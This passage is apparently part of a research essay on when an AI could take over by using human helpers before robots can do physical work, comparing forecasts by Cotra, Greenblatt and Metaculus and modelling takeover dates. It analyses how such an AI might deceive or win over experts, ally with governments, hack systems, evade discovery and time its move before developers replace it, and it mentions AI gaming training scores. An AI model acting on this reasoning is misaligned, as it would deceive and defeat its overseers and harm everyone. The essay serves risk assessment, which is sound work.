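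Even *AI 2027*, which assumes very fast progress, leaves about a year between superhuman science and finished new weapons. During that year, its AI has the support of governments and a large industrial workforce. An AI working in secret would have neither and would probably take longer.

### Fewer helpers with harder jobs

A new weapon could therefore reduce the number of people an AI needs, but it would still need some unless robots were already good enough to do the work. The weapon would mostly change who these people are and when they help. The AI might need fewer soldiers, police and officials to follow its instructions during the takeover, but it would first need scientists, technicians and factory workers to develop and make the weapon.

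Splitting the work into ordinary-looking jobs would hide less from these people than usual, because whoever tests the finished device would see what it does. The AI would have to deceive or win over people with the expertise to recognise a weapon, while the authorities could still seize it.

Until robots could run its power stations, the AI would also need people to run them after it used the weapon. Even if it only threatened to use the weapon, it would need enough workers to stay alive and be willing to come to work.

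This makes the weapon route less of an alternative to human helpers. An AI that can secretly organise a laboratory, a supply chain and a factory already has most of the skills it would need to gain power through people who now hold it. A new weapon might still be worth developing if too few of those people would cooperate. But when it could be ready depends on the slowest of several things, including the science, the ability to manage people, and testing and building, so a scientific breakthrough brings the date forward only if the science was the slowest.

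### Cyber operations

Hacking is the main exception, because all four stages can happen inside computers. An AI can look for a weakness in a copy of some software, test an attack there, reproduce the attack for almost nothing and send it over a network, so it would need few human helpers, and perhaps none. The HAWK result suggests that AI can already do first-rate work at the discovery stage.

Breaking HAWK on paper did not give anyone access to a real system. An attacker still has to get into a particular system, which may differ from the copy used for testing, and stay there undetected. Some important systems aren't connected to the internet. Those at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant weren't, and investigators think someone had to carry Stuxnet inside on a portable drive. Defenders can use AI too. HAWK's withdrawal shows that they can act quickly once an attack is public, but replacing a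 method already used by millions of devices would take much longer.

Successful hacking could give an AI money, secrets for blackmail, more computers to run on and control of drones or factory machines. It could use these to hire or coerce people, or to replace some of them. But hacking can only take over machines that already exist, and it can't repair them when they break.

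## Forecasts of cognitive and physical automation compared

Two dates from the same source give a better estimate of how far physical automation will lag behind cognitive automation than dates from different sources, because whatever makes a source optimistic or cautious will probably affect both of its dates. The gap between one person's date for automating remote work and another person's date for robots partly reflects how optimistic each is about AI. Cotra and Lee, for example, are decades apart on self-sufficient AI.

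Few sources forecast both cognitive and physical automation. In April 2026, Redwood Research published Greenblatt's medians for both and quoted Cotra's for comparison. Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, also has forecasts for both, and the medians used here are from July.

| Forecaster | Mainly cognitive milestone | Median | Milestone that also needs physical work | Median | Difference |
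|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Parity in AI research | Early 2030 | Parity in AI production | Mid-2032 | About 2½ years |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | Early 2031 | Parity in AI production and in war | Late 2034 | About 3¾ years |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 | "General" AI, including a robot test | November 2030 | About 3 years |

The differences are fairly similar, but the milestones are not.

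### Parity in research and in production

Cotra defines parity in a field as the stage at which removing the AIs would slow work more than removing the people would. At a later stage, supremacy, work goes faster without people. Cotra's example in Planned Obsolescence is chess. A person paired with a chess program can still draw against another program by always playing the move their own program suggests, but the person only adds to the cost.

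Cotra expects people to still be better than AI at many important tasks when parity arrives, so firing them would do real damage. Even so, parity in production is a demanding milestone. If the supply chain stopped completely without people, losing the AIs couldn't do more harm than that. By the time AIs reach parity, then, they must be roughly self-sufficient, able to keep the mines, chip factories and power stations running by themselves, at least slowly.

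Cotra thinks AI agents haven't yet reached adequacy, the ability to make any progress without people, even in AI research. If they replaced every human researcher, she expects progress would stop within weeks. But she isn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. We might not notice when AI reaches adequacy, since no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it. Cotra expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year, as the field goes from thousands of researchers to the equivalent of millions.

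Supremacy in production takes longer because AIs also need machines that can act on the world. Cotra thinks that by then every country would rely on a fully automated military, and takeover would be trivial for AIs that wanted it. Takeover might become possible years earlier, while people still did much of the work.

### Greenblatt's forecast includes war

Greenblatt defines parity in AI research in nearly the same way, but he compares firing all the people with going back to the AI of 2020. In Redwood Research, he gives this milestone about a 30% chance by the end of 2028. He gives about 26% to a stricter version, in which firing everyone would slow the work by only about 5%. The small difference suggests that in his fastest scenarios, the researchers become almost unnecessary soon after AI becomes worth more than they are.

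Greenblatt's physical milestone is broader than Cotra's. It covers everything needed to maintain and improve the AI supply chain and to win wars, including mining, construction, weapons research, hacking, strategy and logistics. The AIs must be able to manufacture without people, although Greenblatt allows them a short period to convert existing robots and factories. On the forum LessWrong, where his post also appeared, one reader summed up the forecast as even odds of Skynet, the AI that wages war on humanity in the *Terminator* films, within eight years.

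Greenblatt's gap is probably longer than Cotra's partly because it includes winning wars, but he doesn't forecast that part separately. An AI that could fight a war with its own factories and soldiers would be much more independent than one that took over with the help of human armies. His late-2034 median is therefore a poor guide to when an AI could take over if people do its physical work, and a better guide to when it could win without them.

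Greenblatt's forecasts include ordinary regulation but mostly leave out aggressive government efforts to slow AI down. He also warns that his numbers are unstable and that in the week before publishing them he had moved towards later dates.

### Why two medians can exaggerate the wait

Greenblatt points out that subtracting one median from the other usually gives too long an expected wait, because forecasts of this kind have a long tail of late dates.

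Suppose that automated AI research is equally likely to arrive in 2, 4 or 10 years, and that robots follow 1, 2 or 6 years later, also with equal chances. If the two are independent, there are nine equally likely outcomes. The table gives the number of years until the robots arrive:

| | Robots 1 year later | Robots 2 years later | Robots 6 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research automated in 2 years | 3 | 4 | 8 |
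| Research automated in 4 years | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Research automated in 10 years | 11 | 12 | 16 |

The median time to automated research is 4 years. The nine totals, in order, are 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 11, 12 and 16, so the median time to robots is 8 years. The difference between these medians is 4 years, but the median wait between automated research and robots is only 2, because a long delay at either step is enough to make the robots late. With averages, the difference does equal the wait. The average time is 5⅓ years to automated research and 8⅓ years to robots, and the average wait is 3 years.

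In Greenblatt's forecast, for example, the medians for parity in AI research and for top-expert-dominating AI are around 3.5 years apart, but he thinks the median wait between them is perhaps half that, 1.75 years, if parity comes before 2035. If the same ratio applied to the physical milestones, the median wait after automated research would be about 15 months on Cotra's figures and just under two years on Greenblatt's. The ratio may not carry over, because factories take time to build even when AI progress is very fast.

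The condition about 2035 also matters, because Greenblatt expects an early arrival to go with a short wait and has excluded the slowest cases. In an extreme version of this link between arrival and wait, the earliest arrival in the table would always come with the shortest wait, the middle one with the middle wait and the latest with the longest, so the only possible totals would be 3, 6 and 16 years. The median for robots would then be 6 years, 2 years after the median for automated research, and subtracting the medians would give the right answer overall. But if automated research arrived in only 2 years, the robots would follow 1 year later. The link therefore makes subtraction more accurate overall, but it would still mislead anyone who expects automated research soon.

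### The Metaculus pair

On Metaculus, about 1,800 people have forecast when someone will announce the first weakly general AI, and about 1,900 have forecast the first general AI. The second question includes a robot, but the questions also differ in several other ways, so the three years between their medians can't all be attributed to robotics.

To count as weakly general AI, a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. It must also work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

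General AI must pass a harder Turing test, which lasts two hours, includes images and sound, and has judges who are trying to expose it as an AI. It must also answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, solve programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

Today's models can probably meet the exam and programming requirements, but the two-hour conversation test and the model car remain. A forecaster who expected AI to pass the conversation test in late 2029 would attribute only the last year or so of the gap to robotics. The requirement that one system do everything on the list could also delay an announcement, because a company whose chatbot and robots used different models might see little reason to combine them just for a forecasting question.

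The robot test is hard by current standards, since robots have barely begun to assemble furniture, but one robot in a laboratory would be enough to pass it. AIs that had to maintain their own power stations would need a great many robots, most of them doing messier jobs than building a model at a table. This may be partly why the Metaculus median is earlier than Cotra's and Greenblatt's physical dates.

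The gap also depends on which part of the forecasts we compare. The 25% dates are September 2026 and March 2028, 18 months apart. The 75% dates are November 2029 and October 2036, almost seven years apart. Metaculus users seem to think the harder test might follow quickly but could also take much longer.

Asking forecasters directly about the wait gives a shorter estimate than subtracting the medians. Metaculus users expect superintelligent AI a median of 28 months after weakly general AI, while the medians for weakly general and general AI are 38 months apart. Greenblatt's point about medians could explain some of the difference. But only 357 people have answered the superintelligence question, and some of them may think that AI could be superintelligent before anyone tries having it build a model car.

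Another forecast is weak evidence about what happens after the robot test. The median forecast is that about 40% of Americans will have jobs five years after general AI, compared with about 60% today. About two-thirds of current employment would therefore remain, roughly the share of American work that Epoch AI thinks people can't do remotely. This is consistent with AI having taken over office work while people still do most of the physical work. But only 28 people answered, their range is very wide, and people might keep jobs for reasons unrelated to robots.

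### How automated AI research could bring robots sooner

Both Cotra and Greenblatt expect AI research to affect when physical work is automated. Once AIs do the research, Cotra expects them to produce successors that can learn a new skill from far less data than current systems need. This would particularly help robotics, where data is expensive and robots struggle with unfamiliar objects and places. It would also help AIs learn mining, electrical engineering and chip making. She thinks the main remaining tasks would then be deploying AI in enough places and manufacturing enough machines for it to control.

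In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said she expected AI to outperform the best human experts at remote work in the early 2030s. She thought it could then use human physical labour to build robots for itself. Perhaps a year or two later, robots could be doing all the work of making more AIs, from gathering raw materials to repairing chip factories. She thought AIs would want this whether or not they had already taken over.

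Faster AI research would shorten the development of robot software more than the manufacturing of robots. Suppose good robot software is six years away at today's pace, and companies then need three years to build enough robots. The robots would arrive in year nine. Now suppose AI research becomes automated in year two and robot software then improves four times as fast. The remaining four years of software work would take one year, and the robots would arrive in year six. The wait between automated research and the robots' arrival would fall from seven years to four, but manufacturing would take up three of those four years. If software improved ten times as fast instead of four, the robots would arrive only about seven months sooner.

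These numbers are made up, and better AI could also speed up the factories. But the example shows why automated research brings robots closer without making them arrive at the same time as the automated research itself. Some of the software work would also be hard to speed up, since developers have to collect data from real robots.

Robots might even come before the most capable AI. Asked why his medians for top-expert-dominating AI and for parity in production and war were so close, Greenblatt replied in a LessWrong comment that the physical milestone needs many robots, or some very unusual technology, but doesn't need AI as capable as the best human experts. If AI improves slowly, companies may have time to build plenty of robots first, and AIs with roughly human abilities could run the factories and the military robots. If AI improves quickly, it will probably reach expert level before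 the robots are ready. His two medians are close partly because they combine these cases.

Relying on people would bring an AI takeover forward the most in the fast case, because robots would be furthest behind cognitive automation. In the slow case, the AI might have little need for human helpers by the time it was capable enough to recruit them. Greenblatt says his view of physical automation is unstable because there has been so little serious analysis of it.

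### Forecasts have moved since the spring

Cotra's and Greenblatt's medians come from early 2026, and the evidence about AI research has changed a lot since then. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

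Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded with much earlier dates. All of them now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, gave even odds of reaching it before 2029. The group published the update quickly and warns that the modelling may contain errors, but doubts that any would change the main conclusion.

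A superhuman AI researcher is a slightly stricter milestone than parity in AI research, because the comparison is with the best human team in the world. Yet the new date for it is about three years before Cotra's median for parity and about four years before Greenblatt's.

In August, Cotra reviewed some of her predictions and found that AI was reaching the milestones she had set for the year 30–50% faster than she had expected (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She didn't automatically raise her odds of more extreme events. She had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI, and people she respected had told her in January that her forecasts were too bullish.

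In April, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he would radically shorten his timelines if Anthropic's technical staff really were as productive as if they worked four hours for every hour they put in. METR measured the pace of progress rather than staff productivity. But progress also depends on computing power, so doubling its pace could take much more than doubling staff productivity. METR's result is at least close to the kind of evidence Greenblatt was looking for.

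The new forecasts could still be an overreaction to one report about one company, and forecasters have changed direction before. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked when prominent researchers expected most cognitive work to be automated and found that several moved their dates later during 2025. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 then moved it earlier. But recent forecasts that were wrong have mostly been too cautious. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public had all expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

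These revisions are mainly about cognitive work. If automated research came in late 2027 and Greenblatt's physical date stayed at late 2034, the gap would grow from less than four years to seven. The physical date would probably come earlier too, because faster AI research should bring better robot software. But unless robot factories also become much quicker to build, the physical date should move less than the cognitive one. The news since the spring therefore makes a longer gap more likely, even though it also raises the chance that robots arrive early.

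### Where a competent remote worker fits

None of the cognitive milestones in these pairs exactly measures whether AI can do the work of a competent remote worker. Parity in AI research concerns one unusual job, and AIs could reach it by writing code and running experiments superbly while remaining bad at hiring a contractor or noticing that an official had become suspicious. AI might also become good at ordinary office work before it reached parity with researchers, because most remote jobs don't require the judgement about promising ideas that Greenblatt considers one of AI's main weaknesses in research.

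Weakly general AI is probably too low a standard. A system could pass all four Metaculus tests and still be unable to finish a week's work without help. Top-expert-dominating AI is too high a standard, since a competent remote worker doesn't have to be better at virology than the world's best virologist.

Some forecasts describe something closer to a competent remote worker. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander considers an AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will follow in less than a year, a 50% chance that it will follow in less than four years, and a 75% chance that it will follow in less than ten. If he is right, a competent remote worker could arrive several years before the dates forecast for genius-level AI. A commenter on LessWrong thought in spring 2026 that AI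 might strictly outperform people on virtual projects in two to four years, and match them somewhat earlier. That would put a competent remote worker at around 2028 to 2030, or slightly before.

Organising other people may be the last skill AI acquires. In January, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party for around 20 guests by the end of the year, which would involve finding a date, inviting people, tracking replies and ordering food within a budget. She gave it about a 20% chance of being able to organise a typical wedding for 100. In August she still couldn't tell whether AI could manage the party, and thought the wedding was clearly beyond it because mistakes and poor judgement would matter so much in a real project of that size. By then AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, but organising a party is a more relevant test for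 an AI that would need human helpers.

The physical milestones don't exactly match general-purpose robots either. The Metaculus milestone requires only one capable robot, while Cotra's and Greenblatt's require robots and machines to run almost an entire industry. Robots good enough to replace most human helpers in a takeover could arrive between these milestones.

### Direct forecasts of takeover

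A few people have estimated the risk of takeover itself. In Planned Obsolescence in January, Cotra gave a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control by the end of 2026. She defined such a loss as AIs that operate outside anyone's control and could withstand even a highly coordinated attack by the US military. Over the same period, she gave a 2.5% chance of self-sufficient AI, a 5% chance of top-expert-dominating AI, and a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research.

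Cotra suggested that people might lose control after automated research leads to broadly superhuman AI, which could, for example, acquire a self-sufficient industrial base and defend it with advanced weapons. This example would require far more than human helpers, and the short deadline makes it even less likely. Her 0.5% estimate is therefore weak evidence about how likely a takeover is by an AI that hides behind loyal or unsuspecting people for several years, although she thinks that kind of takeover is plausible too.

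In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the practice of training AI on human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. He was concerned that training rewards AI for getting high scores rather than for being helpful, and that AI is learning to game the scoring. In a podcast the same month, he predicted very rapid progress, with a possible takeover within 6 to 12 months, as Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He called for a pause in development until alignment and security were much better.

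Neither statement specifies an enabling milestone, but the dates are too early for a takeover that waits for a large robot workforce. At recent rates of production, there would be at most a few hundred thousand humanoids in a year. Even in Epoch AI's scenario of a surge in demand, companies would have made fewer than a million by late 2029. A takeover by then would have to rely mainly on people, existing machines or some new technology. Christiano's forecast is compatible with all three, so it supports an early date but doesn't show that human helpers are the reason for it.

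In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of a more than 10% risk of human extinction within a decade, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported. He considered current models low-risk. His estimate isn't tied to an enabling milestone either, and it is harder to turn into a date for takeover because extinction requires more than control. If extinction could come only through an AI takeover, a 10% risk of extinction would imply a 40% risk of takeover, using Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would lead to extinction about 25% of the time. If Hubinger thinks a takeover would almost always cause extinction, the implied risk of takeover is only a little over 10%.

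A decade is also long enough for robots to matter. By Cotra's median forecast, AI could run its own supply chain about four years before Hubinger's deadline, and by Greenblatt's, almost two years before. Metaculus users are much less worried. They put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after general AI arrives at 1%, though no forecaster could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

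## How far the date moves when people replace robots

A simple model that combines forecasts of cognitive and physical automation can show how much sooner an AI could take over if people did its physical work. The inputs below are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic.

### A model with four dates

Let R be the date when AI becomes a competent remote worker. Let B, W and H be the dates when enough robots, a novel weapon and enough human help become available to it. The AI needs R and any one of the others, so the earliest date at which takeover is possible is

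max(R, min(B, W, H)),

where min picks the earliest date in its brackets and max picks the latest. If people can't do the physical work, H drops out:

max(R, min(B, W)).

If R = 2030, B = 2033, W = 2034 and H = 2031, the AI has to wait for robots until 2033 without human help. With human help, takeover becomes possible in 2031, two years earlier.

In this example, moving R a year either way doesn't change the date as long as H stays in 2031. But H should move with R, because people are no use to an AI that can't organise them, so the date can still depend mainly on remote-worker AI. We can write H = R + d, where d is the delay between AI becoming a competent remote worker and having enough human help. In the example, d is one year. If it were three years or more, robots would be ready by the time people were, and human help wouldn't bring the date forward. If d stayed at one year and R came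 in 2028, takeover would become possible in 2029.

The model also treats robots and people as alternatives, although an AI could use both. In Asterisk, Lee expects that for many jobs a specialised robot working with a person will stay cheaper than a humanoid. If an AI needed 10 million people in 2030 but could organise only 1,000, and the number it could organise grew tenfold every year, it would have enough people after four years. If better robots also halved the number it needed every year, it would have enough after about three.

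### Adding probabilities

Using single dates can hide the value of human help. If H were 2035, it would not affect the formula's result, because robots arrive in 2033. But if robots have a 50% chance of being ready by 2033 and human help has an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one is ready by then is 65%.

Leaving weapons out, let q be the chance that human help is enough for a takeover by 2032, given that AI is a competent remote worker by then. The chance that takeover is possible by 2032 is

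P(R by 2032) × (q + (1 − q) × P(B by 2032 given R)).

If the chance of a competent remote worker is 0.5 and the chance of robots given R is 0.4, the total is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 when human help can't be enough. It rises to 0.23 when q is 0.1 and to 0.35 when q is 0.5. The next table also shows what happens if robots are less likely or more likely to be ready:

| Chance that human help is enough (q) | 10% chance of robots | 40% chance of robots | 80% chance of robots |
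|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 23% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 27.5% | 35% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The total is most sensitive to the chance of a competent remote worker, because neither people nor robots help without one. Adding ten percentage points to that chance raises the total from 35% to 42%. Adding ten points to q instead raises it to 38%, and adding ten points to the chance of robots raises it to 37.5%.

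We know less about q than about the other two inputs. Forecasters have published dates for milestones close to those two, but there is no comparable forecast for q. Moving q from 0 to 1 raises the total from 20% to 50%, so two people who agree about AI and robots could still disagree greatly about takeover.

### From probabilities to years

The same reasoning gives the change in the median date. Assume that human help, if it is enough at all, is available as soon as AI becomes a competent remote worker. Otherwise the AI waits for robots, which have the same chance of arriving in each year that passes. If the median wait for robots is m years and q is less than one half, the median wait before takeover is possible is

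m × (1 + log₂(1 − q)).

A 10% chance that human help is enough shortens the median wait by about 15%, and a 25% chance shortens it by about 42%. At 50% or more, the median wait is zero.

| Chance that human help is enough (q) | Robots have a median wait of 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 months sooner | 5 months sooner | 18 months sooner |
| 0.25 | 5 months sooner | 15 months sooner | Just over 4 years sooner |
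| 0.5 or more | 1 year sooner | 3 years sooner | 10 years sooner |

Human help therefore moves the date most for people who expect robots to be slow to arrive. Someone who takes comfort from thinking robots are a decade behind remote-worker AI should care a lot about whether q is 0.1 or 0.5, but the question hardly matters to someone who expects robots within a year.

### The gaps in published scenarios and forecasts

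The sources differ in what they measure as well as in how long they expect the gap to be:

| Source | Cognitive milestone | Physical milestone | Gap | Outcome it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Cheap remote worker | A million robots a month | 17 months | Control before the robots, extinction after them |
| Cotra's interview | AI better than experts at remote work | Robots do all the work of making more AIs | Perhaps 1–2 years | Self-sufficiency, which extinction normally requires |
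| Cotra's medians | Parity in AI research | Parity in AI production | About 2½ years | Self-sufficiency |
| Greenblatt's medians | Parity in AI research | Parity in AI production and war | About 3¾ years | Control by force, without human help |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | General AI, including one capable robot | About 3 years | Neither |
| Davidson and Hadshar | AI able to direct manual workers | Robot factories | A few years for AI direction to raise output tenfold | Neither |
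| Binder | Full automation, including physical work | 20 million robots | About 4 years | Neither |
| Lee | AI able to direct people in all physical work | Robots that can replace them at reasonable cost | 10 years or more | Self-sufficiency |
| Karnofsky | Human-level remote worker | Robots building military equipment | No figure | Control |

Except for Lee's, the gaps with figures range from about one to four years. These estimates agree less than they appear to, because Binder starts counting only when robots can already do the work, and Metaculus requires just one robot. Greenblatt points out that subtracting medians also tends to exaggerate the wait.

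Human help could bring an AI takeover forward by, at most, roughly the length of the gap. It would bring extinction forward little or not at all, because an AI that wants to survive can't kill its workers until machines can replace them. With the example dates, an AI could take control in 2031 but would still need people until at least 2033.

"Control" also has more than one meaning. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky defines defeat as AIs being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he excludes subtle manipulation. An AI that governed through trusted advice, as in *AI 2027*, would not meet his standard until it could also win an open conflict. It would probably need more human help to win one, so H would be later.

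### Finding and managing helpers

An AI that relies on people has to find, pay, persuade and supervise them. Some of this is ordinary office work. Online marketplaces already let AI agents find and pay people to run physical errands, but running an errand is very different from guarding a building during a coup.

Persuasion and supervision are the main reasons to expect a delay between R and H. Cotra predicted that AI would struggle to organise a wedding, and wedding guests at least want the event to succeed. If a competent remote worker had an independent 80% chance of being good enough at each of the four tasks, it would have a 41% chance of being good enough at all of them. At 60% each, the chance would be 13%. The real chances are probably linked, since an AI that is good at persuading people is likely to be good at supervising them, and that would make q higher than these figures.

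An AI could make up for some of its weaknesses by hiring managers or taking control of an organisation that already has them. A factory, for example, has foremen, a payroll and people who know how to settle quarrels. But each manager would see more of the plan than the workers below them and have more power to stop it.

The difficulty also depends on how many people the AI needs at the start. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs begin by asking a few human allies to rent servers and buy property for an "AI headquarters". People would own it on paper, so the authorities might find it hard to recognise the danger. As the headquarters gained allies and weapons, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Starting with a few allies seems more feasible than secretly recruiting millions of people, although the headquarters would be vulnerable to a blockade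 if it still bought its food, chips and electricity from outside.

A friendly government could supply much more, because it already has soldiers, power stations and ways to make people follow orders. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might make a deal with a government, and in *AI 2027* the intelligence agencies' main worry about a rogue AI is that it will ally with a foreign adversary for protection. So q may depend more on whether an AI can win over a few leaders than on whether it can manage a million strangers. But those leaders would have their own aims, and might keep the AI under guard while they used it.

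### The risk of discovery

Even a thousand people who knew the plan would be unlikely to keep it secret, so a large workforce would have to be unaware of it or unable to stop it. Unaware helpers are safer for the AI, but they are better suited to routine work than to a coup. Soldiers ordered to arrest the government will know that something unusual is happening, even if they don't know an AI is behind it. They may still obey if the order seems to come from the right person. An AI might therefore have enough human help to keep itself running long before it has enough to win a confrontation.

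The longer an AI depends on people, the more likely it is to be discovered. If the chance of discovery were 5% each year, it would be about 10% over two years and 40% over ten. The AI would depend on people longest if robots were slow to arrive, which is also when human help would bring the takeover date forward the most.

An AI could survive being discovered. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, where people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. Early incidents might make people more alert, or they might seem too minor to justify switching off a profitable technology. An AI that commanded an army, or that hospitals and banks couldn't do without, could also survive discovery more easily than one running on a few rented servers.

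### If robots follow quickly

Using people instead of robots brings the takeover date forward only a little if robots would be ready soon after. With the original dates, moving B from 2033 to 2031 eliminates the two-year advantage. This could happen if AI research greatly speeds up robot software development and factories expand quickly. Epoch AI notes that humanoid makers haven't yet invested much in highly automated production lines because demand hasn't required it, so their fast growth might continue if robots become more useful.

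A takeover through people might also take longer. Stalin, who had no superhuman abilities, became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922 and used the post to appoint allies and outmanoeuvre rivals, but it took him until about 1929 to become the country's unchallenged leader. An AI that could talk to every official at once might be much faster, though it would still have to wait for elections and promotions and earn people's trust. If it began in 2031 and needed three years, it would finish in 2034, the same year as an AI that waited until 2033 for robots and then needed one year.

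Using people could make takeover possible earlier without making it happen earlier. An AI might prefer to wait for robots because people could report it to the police. But waiting is risky too, because developers might replace the AI, improve their monitoring or build a rival. Suppose an attempt that relies on people has a 40% chance of success, while one with robots two years later has an 80% chance. If the AI has a 30% chance of losing its opportunity in each of those years, waiting gives it a 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 39% chance overall. The two options are then almost equally good, and a small change in any of these numbers could change which is better.

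### Slow organisations

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than AI's capabilities will. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but it may, for example, speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want to study how to shorten such delays safely, and criticise both people who ignore the delays and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If they are right, R could come early without H or B also coming early.

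Recent reports from companies support them. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports executives saying that most companies hadn't worked out what to do after giving their workers AI tools. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) describes companies in which a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive in a year, causing infighting and confusion about how to coordinate everyone's work. Mollick thinks this is because AI is still designed for one person at a time, so a company that gives it to 10,000 people just has 10,000 private accounts. These are executives' impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that even very capable AI can be hard for an organisation to use.

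A takeover could require far fewer adopters than transforming the economy would. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* made a similar argument in 2025, in reply to an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan. They had pointed out that hospitals and courts mostly use old, simple statistical tools because mistakes can have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project argued that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It thinks the adopters that matter most are AI companies, the government and the military. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

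*AI 2027* gives a consistent account of how AI could take control of a government before transforming most workplaces, though it is a story and not evidence. In October 2027, AI does only a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment has risen by one percentage point over the past year. Two months later, people have probably had their last plausible chance of keeping control. By then the AI is advising the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders, and the officials who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do.

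But people can use AI without obeying it. An official who has it draft a memo every day can still ignore its advice about whom to promote. The few adopters in a takeover would have to hand over much more control than the many adopters in an ordinary economy, and keep doing so when the stakes were high. Even if they did, a general who gave a strange order would need other people to carry it out, and budgets, courts and rival departments would limit what one captured official could do.

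Kapoor and colleagues also want resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing AI risks. Some resilience measures could make it harder for an AI to get human help. For example, a rule that two people must confirm an unusual order in person could make it harder for an AI to act through one official, though it would do little to slow the development of AI or robots.

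Slow organisations could delay robots more than they delay human help. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry has more barriers to AI, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories, though it doesn't think they are insurmountable. If such barriers delayed robots from 2033 to 2037 and weapons from 2034 to 2038, but human help only from 2031 to 2032, human help would bring the date of a possible takeover forward by five years instead of two. If all three were instead delayed by four years, takeover would become possible in 2035 with human help and 2037 without it, still a two-year difference.
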